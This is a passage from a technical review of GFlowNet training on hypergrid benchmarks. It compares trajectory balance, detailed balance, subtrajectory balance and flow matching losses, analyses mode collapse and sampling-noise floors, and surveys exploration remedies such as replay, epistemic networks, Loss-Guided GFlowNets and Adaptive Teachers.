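The gfnx library is written in JAX, which compiles numerical programs to run faster. It compiles the grid and the training loop together. Most earlier libraries run the environment separately on the CPU and, when the network is on a GPU, copy data between the two. On a CPU, Tiapkin and colleagues measured 1,444 trajectory-balance updates per second for gfnx on an eight-dimensional grid with H = 10, compared with 225 for torchgfn. The two libraries reached the same TV on the grid with D = 4 and H = 20.

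At those speeds, a run of one million trajectories in batches of 16 takes about 43 seconds with gfnx and 4.6 minutes with torchgfn. In 2022, Whitammer and colleagues needed about two hours for a run of the same length, and ten processor-days for all 120 runs (24 settings with five random seeds each). On the eight-dimensional grid, 120 runs with gfnx would take under an hour and a half, though the comparison is rough because the grids and processors differ. Researchers can therefore run dozens of seeds per setting. This matters for mode collapse because one run may find a corner that another misses, and an average over five runs can hide the difference.

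## What the hypergrid experiments found

In experiments on small hypergrids in 2021 and 2022, every standard GFlowNet loss learned the right distribution, and trajectory balance (TB) learned it slightly faster than the others on one of the two grids. In 2026 experiments on larger grids, TB missed most of the modes, while detailed balance (DB) and subtrajectory balance (SubTB) came close to the lowest error the test can measure.

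### Flow matching against MCMC and reinforcement learning

Bengio and colleagues trained their first GFlowNets with flow matching (FM) on the grid with D = 4 and H = 8, which has 16 modes. They set R0 to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and averaged ten runs for each setting. They compared the GFlowNet with a Metropolis–Hastings chain, the basic form of MCMC, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. A mode counted as found after one visit. The GFlowNet found all 16 modes in less computing time and with fewer states visited than either of the other methods.

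Lowering R0 slowed the GFlowNet only slightly but slowed MCMC severely. A chain on a plateau accepts a proposed step down into the trough with probability 1/6 at R0 = 0.1 and 1/501 at R0 = 0.001. MCMC needed exponentially more samples than the GFlowNet to reach a given L1 error.

PPO performed equally well at every value of R0, but it found the modes much more slowly than the GFlowNet. It also needed a very large bonus for randomness, with a weight of 0.5, when the usual values are far below 1. Soft Actor-Critic, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, never found more than 10 of the 16 modes. It settled on one mode early and put all its probability there. Both algorithms ran without the corrected rewards that make reinforcement learning equivalent to a GFlowNet.

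Even an untrained policy visits every mode in a long enough run, so the distribution of samples is better evidence than the mode count. Bengio and colleagues drew 30,000 samples from a GFlowNet trained on an 8-by-8 grid, and their distribution matched the target almost perfectly. The paths to the mode at (6,6) were well spread but leaned towards the other corners, perhaps because of a bias from early training.

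In another test on the four-dimensional grid, the samplers trained on an estimate of the reward. Bengio and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value from nearby measurements, to 512 cells that included only 4 of the 16 modes. In each round, the sampler trained on the model's predictions and proposed 16 cells, whose true rewards were added to the data for the next fit. This setup is closer to how a chemist would use a sampler. At R0 = 0.1, the GFlowNet found 10 modes within five rounds, while MCMC took ten rounds to find as many. PPO had found 8 by the end. The GFlowNet's lead was smaller than on the plain grid.

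The same paper also gives an early demonstration of how much the training data matter. Bengio and colleagues trained GFlowNets on fixed sets of trajectories on a 30-by-30 grid with a rippled reward. One set came from a policy that chose actions at random. They made the other by picking cells evenly across the grid and walking back from each to the start. The second set gave a much better match with the target, although both sets left out many cells. They offered this as an illustration and did not tune either run.

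### Three losses on two small grids

In 2022, Whitammer and colleagues compared TB, DB and FM on two grids of 4,096 cells each, one with D = 4 and H = 8, the other with D = 2 and H = 64. They used the same three values of R0 and five random seeds, and measured the L1 error over the last 200,000 visited states.

All three losses reached the same minimum in every setting. TB and DB tended to reach it faster than FM, and TB was slightly faster than DB in four dimensions. The errors of PPO and MCMC were too large to fit on the plots. Whitammer and colleagues called the grid easier than their other tasks and included it mainly for completeness.

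The shared minimum may be little more than sampling noise. A hand calculation puts the noise floor for 200,000 samples at 0.04 to 0.11 on the four-dimensional grid, depending on R0, and at 0.06 to 0.10 on the 64-by-64 grid. Once the curves level off in that range, the losses can be compared only on speed. Even the speed gap between FM and TB or DB is hard to interpret, because the FM runs used the 2021 code unchanged, whereas Whitammer and colleagues had searched for a good learning rate for the other two.

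The choice of backward policy had the largest effect in the comparison. On the 64-by-64 grid, models that learned P_B converged much faster than models with a uniform P_B. The learned models tended to move along one axis at a time, which makes the policy much simpler. At R0 = 0.001, a policy that starts along the bottom row should leave that row with a probability of about 0.00016 at each of the 32 trough cells, by hand calculation. The network therefore has to learn only one value for those cells, whereas under a uniform P_B the correct probabilities change from cell to cell.

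### Larger grids in 2026

After these results TB looked like the natural default, and Whitammer and colleagues recommended it as one. Lei and colleagues tested it in May 2026 on four-dimensional grids with H = 16 and H = 32, which have 65,536 and about a million cells. They trained each loss for 30,000 updates with 32 trajectories per update, then drew 100,000 samples from the final policy. The errors are means over five seeds, with standard deviations:

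| Loss | L1 error, H = 16 | L1 error, H = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| TB | 1.420 ± 0.172 | 1.875 ± 0.000 |
| FM | 0.847 ± 0.483 | 1.875 ± 0.000 |
| DB | 0.277 ± 0.004 | 0.674 ± 0.002 |
| SubTB | 0.270 ± 0.002 | 0.682 ± 0.001 |

The figure 1.875 is what a sampler scores if it covers one corner and misses the other fifteen. At H = 32 the background reward is so low that the 16 corners share practically the whole target equally. A sampler that stays in one corner omits 15/16 of the target, and its L1 error is twice that share:

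$$2\left(1 - \frac{1}{16}\right) = 1.875.$$

Sampling noise does not change the score of 1.875, because the sampler draws each cell in its one corner about 16 times too often. An ordinary plateau cell should appear 1.2 times in 100,000 draws but appears about 20 times, so its count practically never falls below the target, and the random deviations cancel in the sum. The score would still be 1.875 even if the sampler got the proportions inside the corner somewhat wrong. The standard deviation is zero to three decimals, so all ten runs with TB and FM must have ended with the sampler confined to one corner. Lei and colleagues' plots of the samples also show that samplers trained with either loss concentrate on a single mode.

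By the same arithmetic, TB's score of 1.420 at H = 16 roughly matches a sampler that covers four or five of the 16 corners evenly and omits the rest, and FM's 0.847 matches one that covers about nine. FM's standard deviation is equivalent to about four corners, so some of its runs did far better than others, and its average doesn't represent a typical run.

### How good were detailed balance and subtrajectory balance?

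An L1 error of 0.67 looks poor until one compares it with the noise floor for 100,000 draws. Lei and colleagues' version of the reward gives 4,096 plateau cells at H = 16, including 256 peaks, and 65,536 plateau cells at H = 32, including 4,096 peaks. The partition functions are

$$Z_{16} = 65.5 + 2{,}048 + 512 \approx 2{,}626, \qquad Z_{32} = 10.5 + 32{,}768 + 8{,}192 \approx 40{,}970,$$

where the three terms are the background, the plateau bonus and the peak bonus. The expected deviations for 100,000 independent draws, again calculated by hand, are as follows.

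| Part of the grid | Expected draws per cell, H = 16 | Share of the floor, H = 16 | Expected draws per cell, H = 32 | Share of the floor, H = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks | 95 | 0.02 | 6.1 | 0.08 |
| Rest of the plateaus | 19 | 0.13 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| Troughs | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
| Total | | 0.20 | | 0.62 |

DB and SubTB were therefore within 0.08 of a perfect sampler's score at H = 16 and within 0.06 at H = 32. Most of the rise in error from 0.27 to 0.67 is sampling noise, because the same 100,000 draws are spread over 16 times as many plateau cells. The rise is almost no evidence that the samplers are less accurate on the larger grid.

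A sampler could still miss a mode with gaps this small. By hand calculation, a sampler that omits one corner completely but is otherwise perfect would score about 0.26 at H = 16 and 0.66 at H = 32, slightly better than DB and SubTB did. With two corners missing, it would score 0.35 and 0.71, worse than both. So the table rules out two completely missing corners, but not one. The near-identical scores across seeds make it more likely that the gaps come from small errors in many cells. Reporting the share of samples in each of the 16 corners would show whether one is missing, since each should receive about 6,000 of the 100,000 draws.

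### Why trajectory balance fell behind

TB was slightly the best method in the earlier study and the worst in Lei and colleagues' study, which differed in several ways. Lei and colleagues lowered R0 as they enlarged the grid, from 0.1 at H = 8 to 0.001 at H = 16 and 0.00001 at H = 32. They also moved the peaks. The earlier formula gives the extra reward of 2 to cells in a band a little inside the outer edge. Theirs gives it to every cell whose coordinates are all more than 0.4 from the middle of their axes, which includes the outermost cells. The starting cell is one of these, so a builder that stops at once gets the highest reward on the grid.

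The next table sets the grids side by side. The trough widths and the average numbers of increases come from hand calculation.

| | 2022, D = 4, H = 8 | 2022, D = 2, H = 64 | 2026, D = 4, H = 16 | 2026, D = 4, H = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 16 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Lowest R0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Cells across a trough | 4 | 32 | 8 | 16 |
| Average increases by a correct sampler | 14 | 63 | 30 | 62 |
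| Learning rate of the policy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Updates | up to 62,500 | up to 62,500 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Result for TB | converged | converged | L1 error 1.420 | L1 error 1.875 |

No single measure of the grid's difficulty explains the failure at H = 16. TB had converged on the small four-dimensional grid of 2022, which has at least as many corners and was tested with an R0 at least as low. It had also converged on the 64-by-64 grid, where the troughs are four times as wide and the trajectories about twice as long. The cause must be a combination of these features, the new position of the peaks, or the way Lei and colleagues trained the networks. At H = 32, the much lower R0 is another possible cause.

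Long trajectories make TB's gradient noisier, but this noise cannot fully explain why TB collapsed on the grid with H = 32. A correct sampler makes 62 increases on average on that grid, and 63 on the 64-by-64 grid, where TB succeeded.

A combination of many corners and wide troughs is a plausible explanation. On a two-dimensional grid, a quarter of the cells lie on a plateau, so a policy that leaves one corner soon finds another. In four dimensions, only one cell in 16 lies on a plateau. The small grid with H = 8 has the same proportion, but there an untrained policy continues for the six steps needed to reach the next plateau 26% of the time. At H = 16, it needs 12 steps and continues that long 7% of the time. At H = 32, it needs 24 steps and continues that long in about one of every 200 trajectories.

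Exploration settings probably mattered less than one might think. Lei and colleagues used random actions and a store of high-reward samples only in their RNA experiments, so models trained with the standard losses had neither on the grid. Whitammer and colleagues also listed no extra exploration among their grid settings.

Some methods may also have trained on samples from the true distribution. On the grid, Lei and colleagues drew some trajectories by picking a finished cell from that distribution and walking back to the start. Their appendix describes this for their own modified method, which took half of each batch from such trajectories. The TB result suggests that the four standard losses did not use them. If half of each TB batch had come from these trajectories, 15 out of 16 of them would have ended in the missing corners with an enormous loss, and TB could hardly have stayed in one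 corner for 30,000 updates. The comparison among the standard losses therefore looks fair, but the comparison with the modified method does not test mode discovery on equal terms.

The optimiser settings also differed. At the learning rates used, Adam could move a parameter by a total of about 3 in the 2026 runs and about 60 in the longest 2022 runs. But DB succeeded within the same limit. Lei and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001 and chose the lowest for the grid. Since they tried nothing lower, a lower rate might have worked better.

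Lei and colleagues' own explanation is also about speed. They suggest that DB's policy converges more slowly because it has to learn a flow for every state, and that this helps on a grid where other modes are hard to find, because the sampler has more time to explore before it settles. SubTB also learns state flows and did equally well, which is consistent with this explanation. They add that slower convergence doesn't always help, since DB found fewer modes than TB in the RNA task.

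The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it directly. A run of TB with a learning rate of 0.00001 and ten times as many updates would show whether a slower policy is enough. The FM result also fits this explanation poorly, because FM learns a flow for every arrow and so has at least as many quantities to estimate as DB, yet it still collapsed completely at H = 32. An error in the FM code is unlikely to be the reason, because FM did well on Lei and colleagues' own grid with H = 8 and R0 = 0.1, as measured by their estimated bound on the sampler's total variation error.

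A closer look at the gradients suggests a more specific reason why TB and DB differ, though it is a hypothesis and no run in the paper isolates it. Suppose that at H = 32 a trajectory leaves the first corner and stops in the trough. Let the model's flow through that trough cell be 1 and its probability of stopping there 1/5. The reward is 0.00001, so the log-ratio for the stop action is

$$\ln\frac{1 \times 0.2}{0.00001} \approx 9.9.$$

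With DB, this error affects only the last step. The update lowers the cell's estimated flow and the probability of stopping there. This raises the probability of moving on, so the next builder that enters the trough is likely to get further across. The steps that led out of the corner keep their probabilities until the lower flow estimate has propagated back to them.

With TB, if the earlier steps are balanced, the same log-ratio of 9.9 lowers the probability of every step in the trajectory. The sampler therefore learns to avoid the trough at the same time as it learns not to stop there, so TB's fast credit assignment makes the sampler less likely to cross the trough.

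Once a sampler has collapsed into one corner, it is on the same kind of plateau as in the two-mode example. At H = 32, Z_θ would settle near that corner's total reward of 2,560 instead of the true Z of 40,970, and on-policy TB would provide almost no gradient toward the other corners. Comparing Z_θ with the true Z, on a benchmark where it is known, would expose this failure immediately. DB does not follow the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, which may also help it.

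FM also compares flows locally, so it fits this account no better than it fits Lei and colleagues' own. Running TB at H = 16 with the 2022 reward and learning rates, then changing one setting at a time, would show which changes matter. Until then, the safest reading is that TB can lose most modes under settings where DB keeps nearly all of them, for reasons that remain partly unknown.

### The order in which modes appear

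Final scores do not show when a sampler finds each mode. Holeczek and colleagues followed one training run of 10,000 iterations on a 20-by-20 grid with four modes, as part of a case study of GFlowState, their tool for visualizing GFlowNet training. A co-author who researches GFlowNets interpreted the visualizations.

For almost half the run, the sampler reached only the mode in the bottom-left corner, next to the start. It first reached the top-right mode after about 4,500 iterations and the remaining two after about 5,000. Anyone who had stopped the run at iteration 4,000 would have reported mode collapse. The researcher said that such sudden discoveries are common in GFlowNet training.

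The sampler found the farthest mode before the two nearer ones, an order that the geometry of the grid favours. The builder can only increase its coordinates, so if it never stops early, it must end up in the top-right corner, whatever path it takes. To reach the top-left corner, it has to move up many times while hardly moving right. If the plateaus are five cells wide, as they would be with the original reward, a builder that chooses each move by a coin toss and does not stop passes through the top-left plateau about 1% of the time, by hand calculation, and the bottom-right plateau equally rarely. So once a sampler has learned not to stop in the trough, it finds the far corner almost automatically, but it needs a consistent preference for one direction to find either of the other two.

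After the discoveries, the probability of the steps towards the first mode fell, as it should, because that mode's share of the samples should drop from nearly all to about a quarter. Average loss was highest in the centre of the grid, where the reward is low and the sampler rarely goes. Both observations match the theory, but they come from a single run, so they don't show how often a sampler fails to make the second discovery.

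### When is a GFlowNet worth its training cost?

The comparisons so far take it for granted that training a network is worthwhile. Fard (2025), in *Benchmarking GFlowNets against MCMC*, questioned this in a study at the University of Tehran. Fard replaced the plateaus with a smooth peak at each corner c of the grid:

$$R(x) = R_0 + \sum_{c} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - c\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

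The parameter σ sets the width of the peaks. At σ = 2, a cell one step from a corner has 78% of the corner's height. At σ = 0.1, that cell has only the background reward, so each peak is a single cell and the rewards of nearby cells don't indicate where it is.

The grids had H = 8 and two, four or eight dimensions. Each GFlowNet trained for 3,000 iterations with batches of 2,048 and was compared with 2,048 Metropolis–Hastings chains that all started at the origin. A mode counted as found if at least one sample lay within one step of its corner. In two and four dimensions, the chains found nearly all the modes almost at once. The first four rows below give the average counts over three seeds in eight dimensions, where the grid has about 17 million cells and 256 modes. The last two rows give hand calculations of how many modes a perfect sampler would find in one batch of 2,048.

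| Method | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| TB | 18 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| DB | 38 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MCMC | 8 | 16 | 15 | 11 |
| Perfect sampler, R0 = 0.001 | 18 | 84 | 33 | 29 |
| Perfect sampler, R0 = 0.01 | 11 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Fard concludes that GFlowNets are worth using only in large spaces with smooth rewards, and that MCMC is the better choice when the peaks are sharp. Training a GFlowNet took about 1,500 seconds on average, while running the MCMC chains took less than 3 seconds. Even at σ = 2, where DB found almost five times as many modes as MCMC, it used about 500 times as much computing time.

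Fard's design cannot answer this worthwhile question, because its only score is the number of modes found, and a sampler can raise that number by sampling inaccurately. At σ = 2, a perfect sampler would find about 18 modes if R0 were 0.001, and no more than about 20 even if R0 were zero. DB's best result, which the study treats as its main success, was 38. If that count comes from a single batch, as the paper's definition implies, DB was drawing cells near the corners far too often.

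The results for sharp peaks depend on R0 in a similar way. Fard varied R0 between 0.001 and 0.1 but does not say which value produced the table. If it was 0.01, a perfect sampler would find about 3 modes at σ = 0.1, the same as TB, and MCMC's 11 would mean the chains were far from the target distribution. If it was 0.001, a perfect sampler would find about 29, and all four methods fell well short. The results therefore support opposite conclusions depending on R0. Fard could easily have checked how close each method was to the target by computing an L1 error on the four-dimensional grid.

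The paper's account of its results is also unreliable in places. It states that DB consistently outperformed TB, but in the table TB found more modes than DB at every width except the largest. It attributes the GFlowNets' difficulty with sharp peaks to vanishing gradients, but GFlowNet training never uses the slope of the reward. It uses the rewards of the finished objects, and with single-cell peaks nearly all of these rewards equal R0 until the sampler reaches a corner by chance. The FM loss that Fard prints compares the flows themselves instead of their logarithms. Bengio and colleagues had rejected this form in 2021 because it causes numerical trouble, and its use here may be why FM did so badly.

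Fard attributes MCMC's success in four dimensions to saturation, since there are 2,048 chains and only 4,096 cells. The paper describes this as equivalent to running one chain for an infinite time. The two are not equivalent, because all the chains start in the same cell and each still has to cross the troughs on its own. Running many chains does make it more likely that at least one gets across, which is enough for the mode to count as found.

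A fairer test would give both methods the same computing time and measure the whole distribution. At equal time, the chains in eight dimensions could have run about 500 times as long. The better method would also depend on how many samples the user needs, because a GFlowNet does most of its computation once, during training, and then needs little more to produce each independent sample.

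## Remedies that change which trajectories are trained on

A sampler that trains only on its own trajectories gets almost no correction for modes it rarely visits. One remedy is to keep the trajectory balance loss but also train on other trajectories. These can come from random actions or stored samples, which take little extra compute, or from a second GFlowNet trained to find the first one's errors, which takes more. With all these methods, a mode can affect training only after some sampler has reached it.

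### Why trajectory balance needs no importance weights

The TB condition gives one equation for each trajectory. The source of the trajectories affects how often training uses each equation, but not the solution that satisfies them all.

Methods that minimise the reverse KL divergence lack this freedom, because the divergence is an average over the sampler's own trajectories. To estimate it using trajectories from another policy μ, we have to multiply each trajectory's contribution by an importance weight, P_F(τ)/μ(τ). If the two policies differ by a factor of two at each of 20 steps, the weights can differ by a factor of a million, so a few trajectories dominate the estimate and make it noisy. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) lists the absence of this noise among the main advantages of GFlowNets.

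Importance weights would also cancel the benefit of the new trajectories. In the two-mode example, the sampler gives B a probability of 0.000001. If half the training trajectories lead to B, each of those gets an importance weight of 0.000002, and the average gradient on B's score is the same 0.00003 as in on-policy training. Without the weights, the average gradient is about 13.8, which is 500,000 times as large.

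This freedom does not guarantee that the source reaches every mode, or that the compromise is good when the network is too small to satisfy every equation. Such a network fits its most frequent training trajectories best, so the choice of source affects the final sampler.

### Random actions and a higher temperature

The simplest method is to take a uniformly random action in a small fraction ε of steps. This adds almost no computation, but it rarely reaches a distant mode.

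On a grid, random actions can also end a trajectory, because stopping is one of the actions. With ε = 0.05 and two dimensions, each step carries at least a 1/60 chance of a random stop. On the 64-by-64 grid, the next plateau begins 48 steps from the origin. By hand calculation, random stops alone would end 55% of trajectories before they reached it.

*Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of random actions on the deceptive grid, a harder version of the hypergrid. Its best cells have a reward of about 2 and lie behind walls with a reward of 0.00001. Between the walls are areas with a reward of 0.1, where a sampler can settle. The researchers chose ε = 0.01 after trying five values. On a 128-by-128 grid with 676 mode cells, TB with random actions found 555 on average, and plain on-policy TB found 645. On a four-dimensional grid with H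 = 32 and 1,296 modes, random actions increased the number found, but only from 17 to 24.

Raising the temperature T is a less crude way to change the policy's probabilities. The training policy raises each action's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 2, an action with probability 0.001 in a two-way choice rises to about 0.03. A mode that requires four such actions then appears in about one in a million trajectories instead of one in a trillion. An action whose probability is practically zero stays very unlikely, because the method still depends on the current policy.

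### Replay

A replay buffer stores finished objects and their rewards from earlier in training. To reuse an object x, the program walks back from x to the start with P_B, which gives a complete trajectory. It then computes the TB loss on this trajectory with the current policy. Replay therefore needs extra network computation but no new reward evaluations.

Replay mainly helps with modes that a sampler has found and then lost. In *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer*, Vemgal, Lau and Precup (2023) reported that replay led to significantly better mode discovery than on-policy training on the hypergrid and in a molecule task. The buffer can favour objects with a high reward or objects with a high loss. Max Shen and colleagues developed the high-reward approach for biochemical design in 2023. With either approach, the buffer contains only modes that an earlier policy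 reached.

Replay can also make the learned distribution less accurate. On the 128-by-128 deceptive grid, reward-based replay found all 676 modes, but its summed L1 error was 0.74, compared with 0.80 for loss-based replay and 0.36 for on-policy TB. These sums are converted from the per-cell averages that Kim and colleagues report. They suggest that replay prevents collapse but makes the policy harder to learn, so the network underfits.

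The estimate of Z is another possible source of bias. Suppose that half of each batch in the two-mode example consists of replayed copies of B. The values of log Z that would balance A and B are 0 and 13.8, so log Z moves towards their average of 6.9, which corresponds to a Z of 1,000 instead of 2. This makes everything the sampler currently produces look over-sampled. Training correctly lowers the probability of A, but in a larger problem it would also lower the probability of objects that the sampler already produces at the right rate. The effect fades as the policy learns B, provided the network can fit both.

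### Early uses of uncertainty and novelty

In 2023, Jarrid Rector-Brooks and colleagues adapted Thompson sampling, a statistical method for choosing among uncertain options. The network has several final layers, each defining its own policy, and the policies share all earlier layers. For each trajectory or batch, the program picks one policy at random and follows it to the end. The policies tend to disagree where data are scarce, so together they try more options than a single policy would. The extra layers add little computation, but the policies can differ only as far as their separate final layers allow.

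Generative Augmented Flow Networks, which Ling Pan and colleagues introduced in 2022, add a bonus for novelty. One network is trained to match the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. Its error is high in states that have rarely appeared in its training, and this error serves as an additional reward. On the four-dimensional deceptive grid with H = 32, the bonus raised the number of modes found from 17 to 25. While the bonus lasts, it also changes the distribution the sampler is learning.

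Kanika Madan and colleagues avoided this side effect in 2025 with Sibling Augmented GFlowNets. They gave the novelty bonus to an auxiliary sampler and trained the main sampler on trajectories from both samplers, using only the true reward.

### Epistemic networks

An epistemic neural network has an extra random input z, the epistemic index. The variation in its output for a state as z changes measures uncertainty that more data could reduce. Muhammad and Lahlou used this variation for exploration.

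Their policy adds a small network, called an epinet, to an ordinary one:

$$f(s,z) = \mu(s) + \sigma_{\text{learned}}(\phi(s),z) + \sigma_{\text{fixed}}(\phi(s),z).$$

Here μ is the ordinary network's output and φ(s) is its internal description of the state. The fixed part never changes after initialisation. It makes the outputs differ between values of z, and the learned part has to cancel these differences where training data are available. In unfamiliar states they remain, so different values of z lead to different actions. Training proceeds as follows:

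1. Draw z from a normal distribution.
2. Build a trajectory with the policy that f(s, z) defines, keeping z the same throughout.
3. Compute the balance loss for this policy and update the ordinary network and the learned part of the epinet.

In the enhanced version, the fixed part consists of several small networks, and the algorithm picks one at random instead of using a weighted sum of them all. This imitates Thompson sampling, which follows one policy to the end of a trajectory. However, the published algorithm chooses again at every step, so the policy may change direction partway across a trough.

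Muhammad and Lahlou compared the basic and enhanced epistemic versions with on-policy TB and a simplified form of Thompson sampling. All methods used the same number of trajectories, and so the same number of reward evaluations. On an 8-by-8 grid with R0 = 0.0001, both epistemic versions covered all four corners after 100,000 trajectories, while on-policy TB tended to stay near the start. On a 16-by-16 grid with R0 = 0.001 and 32,000 trajectories, only the enhanced version did well, and the basic one's final error was similar to on-policy TB's. In four dimensions, both had lower error curves than the baselines at H = 16 with R0 = 0.001 and at H = 8 with R0 = 0.0001. The baselines could also learn the small two-dimensional grids with more samples, so the gain there was in speed.

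The larger grids had R0 = 0.00001 and used the detailed balance loss, so they do not test TB. The published errors, such as 0.0004, must be averages per cell, because a summed error that small would be far below the sampling noise. Multiplying by the number of cells gives these sums after 200,000 trajectories:

| Grid | Detailed balance | With epinet | Enhanced version | Exactly one corner of four |
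|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.64 | 1.56 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| 128 × 128 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The enhanced version has the lowest error, and Muhammad and Lahlou present it as the better approximation. But an error of about 1.5 is what a sampler gets if it covers one corner and misses the other three, so the epinet may have improved sampling within the first corner without finding another. The table also has no error bars, so differences of this size could be chance.

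This failure is plausible because the epinet changes which steps the policy tries but not how far early trajectories go. Disagreement about a single step is enough to get a trajectory across a narrow trough, but crossing a wide one requires dozens of consecutive steps without stopping.

### Loss-Guided GFlowNets

Loss-Guided GFlowNets use the main sampler's loss to direct an auxiliary sampler. Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025) introduced the method in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, and Malek, Laajil and colleagues (2026) published an extended version under the same title at AAAI.

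They motivate it with a chain of 100 states, at each of which the builder either stops or moves to the next. The two end states have a reward of 101 and the 98 states between them have a reward of 1, so a correct sampler stops at the first state with probability 101/300, or 0.34. On-policy TB took about 190,000 trajectories to find the far end.

An untrained, random policy would reach the far end about once in 10^30 trajectories, so the sampler must have found it gradually. Once the sampler has learned the first state and the next k, it stops at the last of these with probability 1/(101 + k), and only such trajectories reach the edge of the part it has learned. If one visit to the edge were enough to extend this part by one state, reaching the far end would take about 15,000 trajectories. The observed 190,000 correspond to about 13 visits per state. The small rewards in the middle thus help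 the sampler reach the far end. If they were 0.001 instead of 1, each visit to the edge would take about 100,000 trajectories.

The auxiliary sampler makes these stepping stones more valuable. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{aux}} = R(x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}(\tau),$$

where the second term is the main sampler's TB loss on the trajectory and λ sets its weight. Each iteration has four steps:

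1. Draw trajectories from both samplers.
2. Compute the main sampler's loss on the auxiliary sampler's trajectories, and from it R_aux.
3. Update the auxiliary sampler with TB, using R_aux as the reward.
4. Update the main sampler with TB on all the trajectories, using the true reward R.

If a trough cell has a reward of 0.0001 and the main sampler's flow along a path to it is wrong by a factor of 22,000, the log-ratio is 10 and the loss is 100. With λ = 1, the auxiliary sampler's reward for that cell is 100, while a peak that the main sampler has already learned gives it only the ordinary reward of a few units. The auxiliary sampler therefore moves into the trough. As the main sampler learns the near part of the trough, the loss there falls and the highest auxiliary rewards move further out, which can lead the samplers to the next plateau.

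Malek and colleagues tested it with R0 = 0.0001 and three random seeds, against on-policy TB and Sibling Augmented GFlowNets. Their errors also appear to be averages per cell. Converted to sums, they are as follows:

| Grid | On-policy TB | Sibling Augmented | Loss-Guided | Exactly one corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 2, H = 32 | 1.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| D = 2, H = 64 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
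| D = 2, H = 128 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 1.50 |
| D = 2, H = 144 | 1.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| D = 4, H = 8 | 1.71 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1.875 |
| D = 4, H = 16 | 1.87 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.875 |

On-policy TB ended up sampling only one corner on every two-dimensional grid. Both auxiliary methods found all four, since missing even one would have produced an error of 0.5. This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that changing the training trajectories can cure mode collapse. The two auxiliary methods performed almost equally well, so the results don't show that the loss is a better guide than novelty. Malek and colleagues also report that the auxiliary sampler can be switched off without harm once the samplers have found all the modes.

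A trajectory's loss depends on its path as well as on the finished object, so two paths to the same cell can have different auxiliary rewards. GFlowNet theory assumes one reward per object, and Malek and colleagues call this mismatch the method's main limitation. It affects only the auxiliary sampler, because the main sampler still trains on the true reward.

### How Adaptive Teachers differ

Adaptive Teachers, the earlier method of Kim and colleagues, rests on the same idea. The auxiliary sampler is called the Teacher and the main one the Student. With a negative δ meaning too little flow, as elsewhere in these sections, the Teacher's reward is

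$$\log R_{\text{Teacher}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{P_B}\Big[\log\big(\epsilon + (1 + C\,\mathbb{I}[\delta<0])\,\delta^2\big)\Big] + \alpha\log R(x).$$

The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. With C = 19, an error on an under-sampled trajectory counts 20 times as much as an equal error on an over-sampled one. Averaging over backward paths makes the reward a function of the finished object, which avoids the limitation of the loss-guided version. In practice, though, the program estimates the average from a single path.

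The Teacher's reward multiplies the loss by R(x)^α, whereas the loss-guided reward adds the two. The difference matters most in a trough. With α = 0.5, the factor is 0.01 for a cell with reward 0.0001 and 1.6 for a peak with reward 2.5, so at equal loss the Teacher's reward is 158 times larger at the peak. The trough cells then no longer work as stepping stones. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that on the four-dimensional deceptive grid with H = 32, the Teacher helped the Student find 247 modes with α = 0 but only 86 with α = 0.5. They therefore used α = 0 on grids and 0.5 elsewhere.

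Malek and colleagues compared the two methods with α = 0.5 for the Teacher. On the 32-by-32 grid, the summed error was 0.07 for Adaptive Teachers and 0.05 for the loss-guided method. Both had an error of 0.09 on the 64-by-64 grid, and on the 128-by-128 grid the errors were 0.15 for Adaptive Teachers and 0.14 for the loss-guided method. Malek and colleagues conclude that their simpler reward is slightly better, but the result is at best a tie, because the differences are smaller than the spread between seeds and the Teacher ran with a setting that its developers had found unsuitable for grids. Malek and colleagues have stronger evidence that their method is easier to tune, since changes to the Teacher's settings often led to numerical failure.

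Kim and colleagues' own comparison is harder. The next table shows two of their deceptive grids, with L1 errors again converted to sums:

| Training method | Modes of 2,601 (D = 2, H = 256) | L1 error | Modes of 1,296 (D = 4, H = 32) | L1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy TB | 734 | 1.14 | 17 | 1.70 |
| Random actions | 673 | 1.15 | 24 | 1.70 |
| Novelty bonus | 1,045 | 1.02 | 25 | 1.74 |
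| Reward-based replay | 2,165 | 1.02 | 120 | 1.72 |
| Loss-based replay | 2,055 | 1.12 | 47 | 1.71 |
| Teacher | 2,453 | 0.62 | 247 | 1.70 |

In two dimensions, the Teacher found the most modes and came closest to the target distribution. In four dimensions, it found 15 times as many modes as on-policy TB but did not reduce the L1 error. Either the modes it discovered had little effect on the final distribution, or the test could not detect their effect. The second explanation remains possible because Kim and colleagues drew 100,000 samples on a grid of about a million cells and report no noise floor.

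The number of modes also overstates how many regions the samplers reached. Each of the 16 corners has 81 mode cells, by hand calculation, so the Teacher's 247 modes could come from as few as four corners, and the 17 modes that on-policy TB found could all come from one.

Changing the loss did not solve the problem here. Detailed balance, which kept nearly all the modes in Lei and colleagues' tests, found only 7 of the 1,296 modes without a Teacher and 345 with one.

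### Adaptive Complementary Exploration

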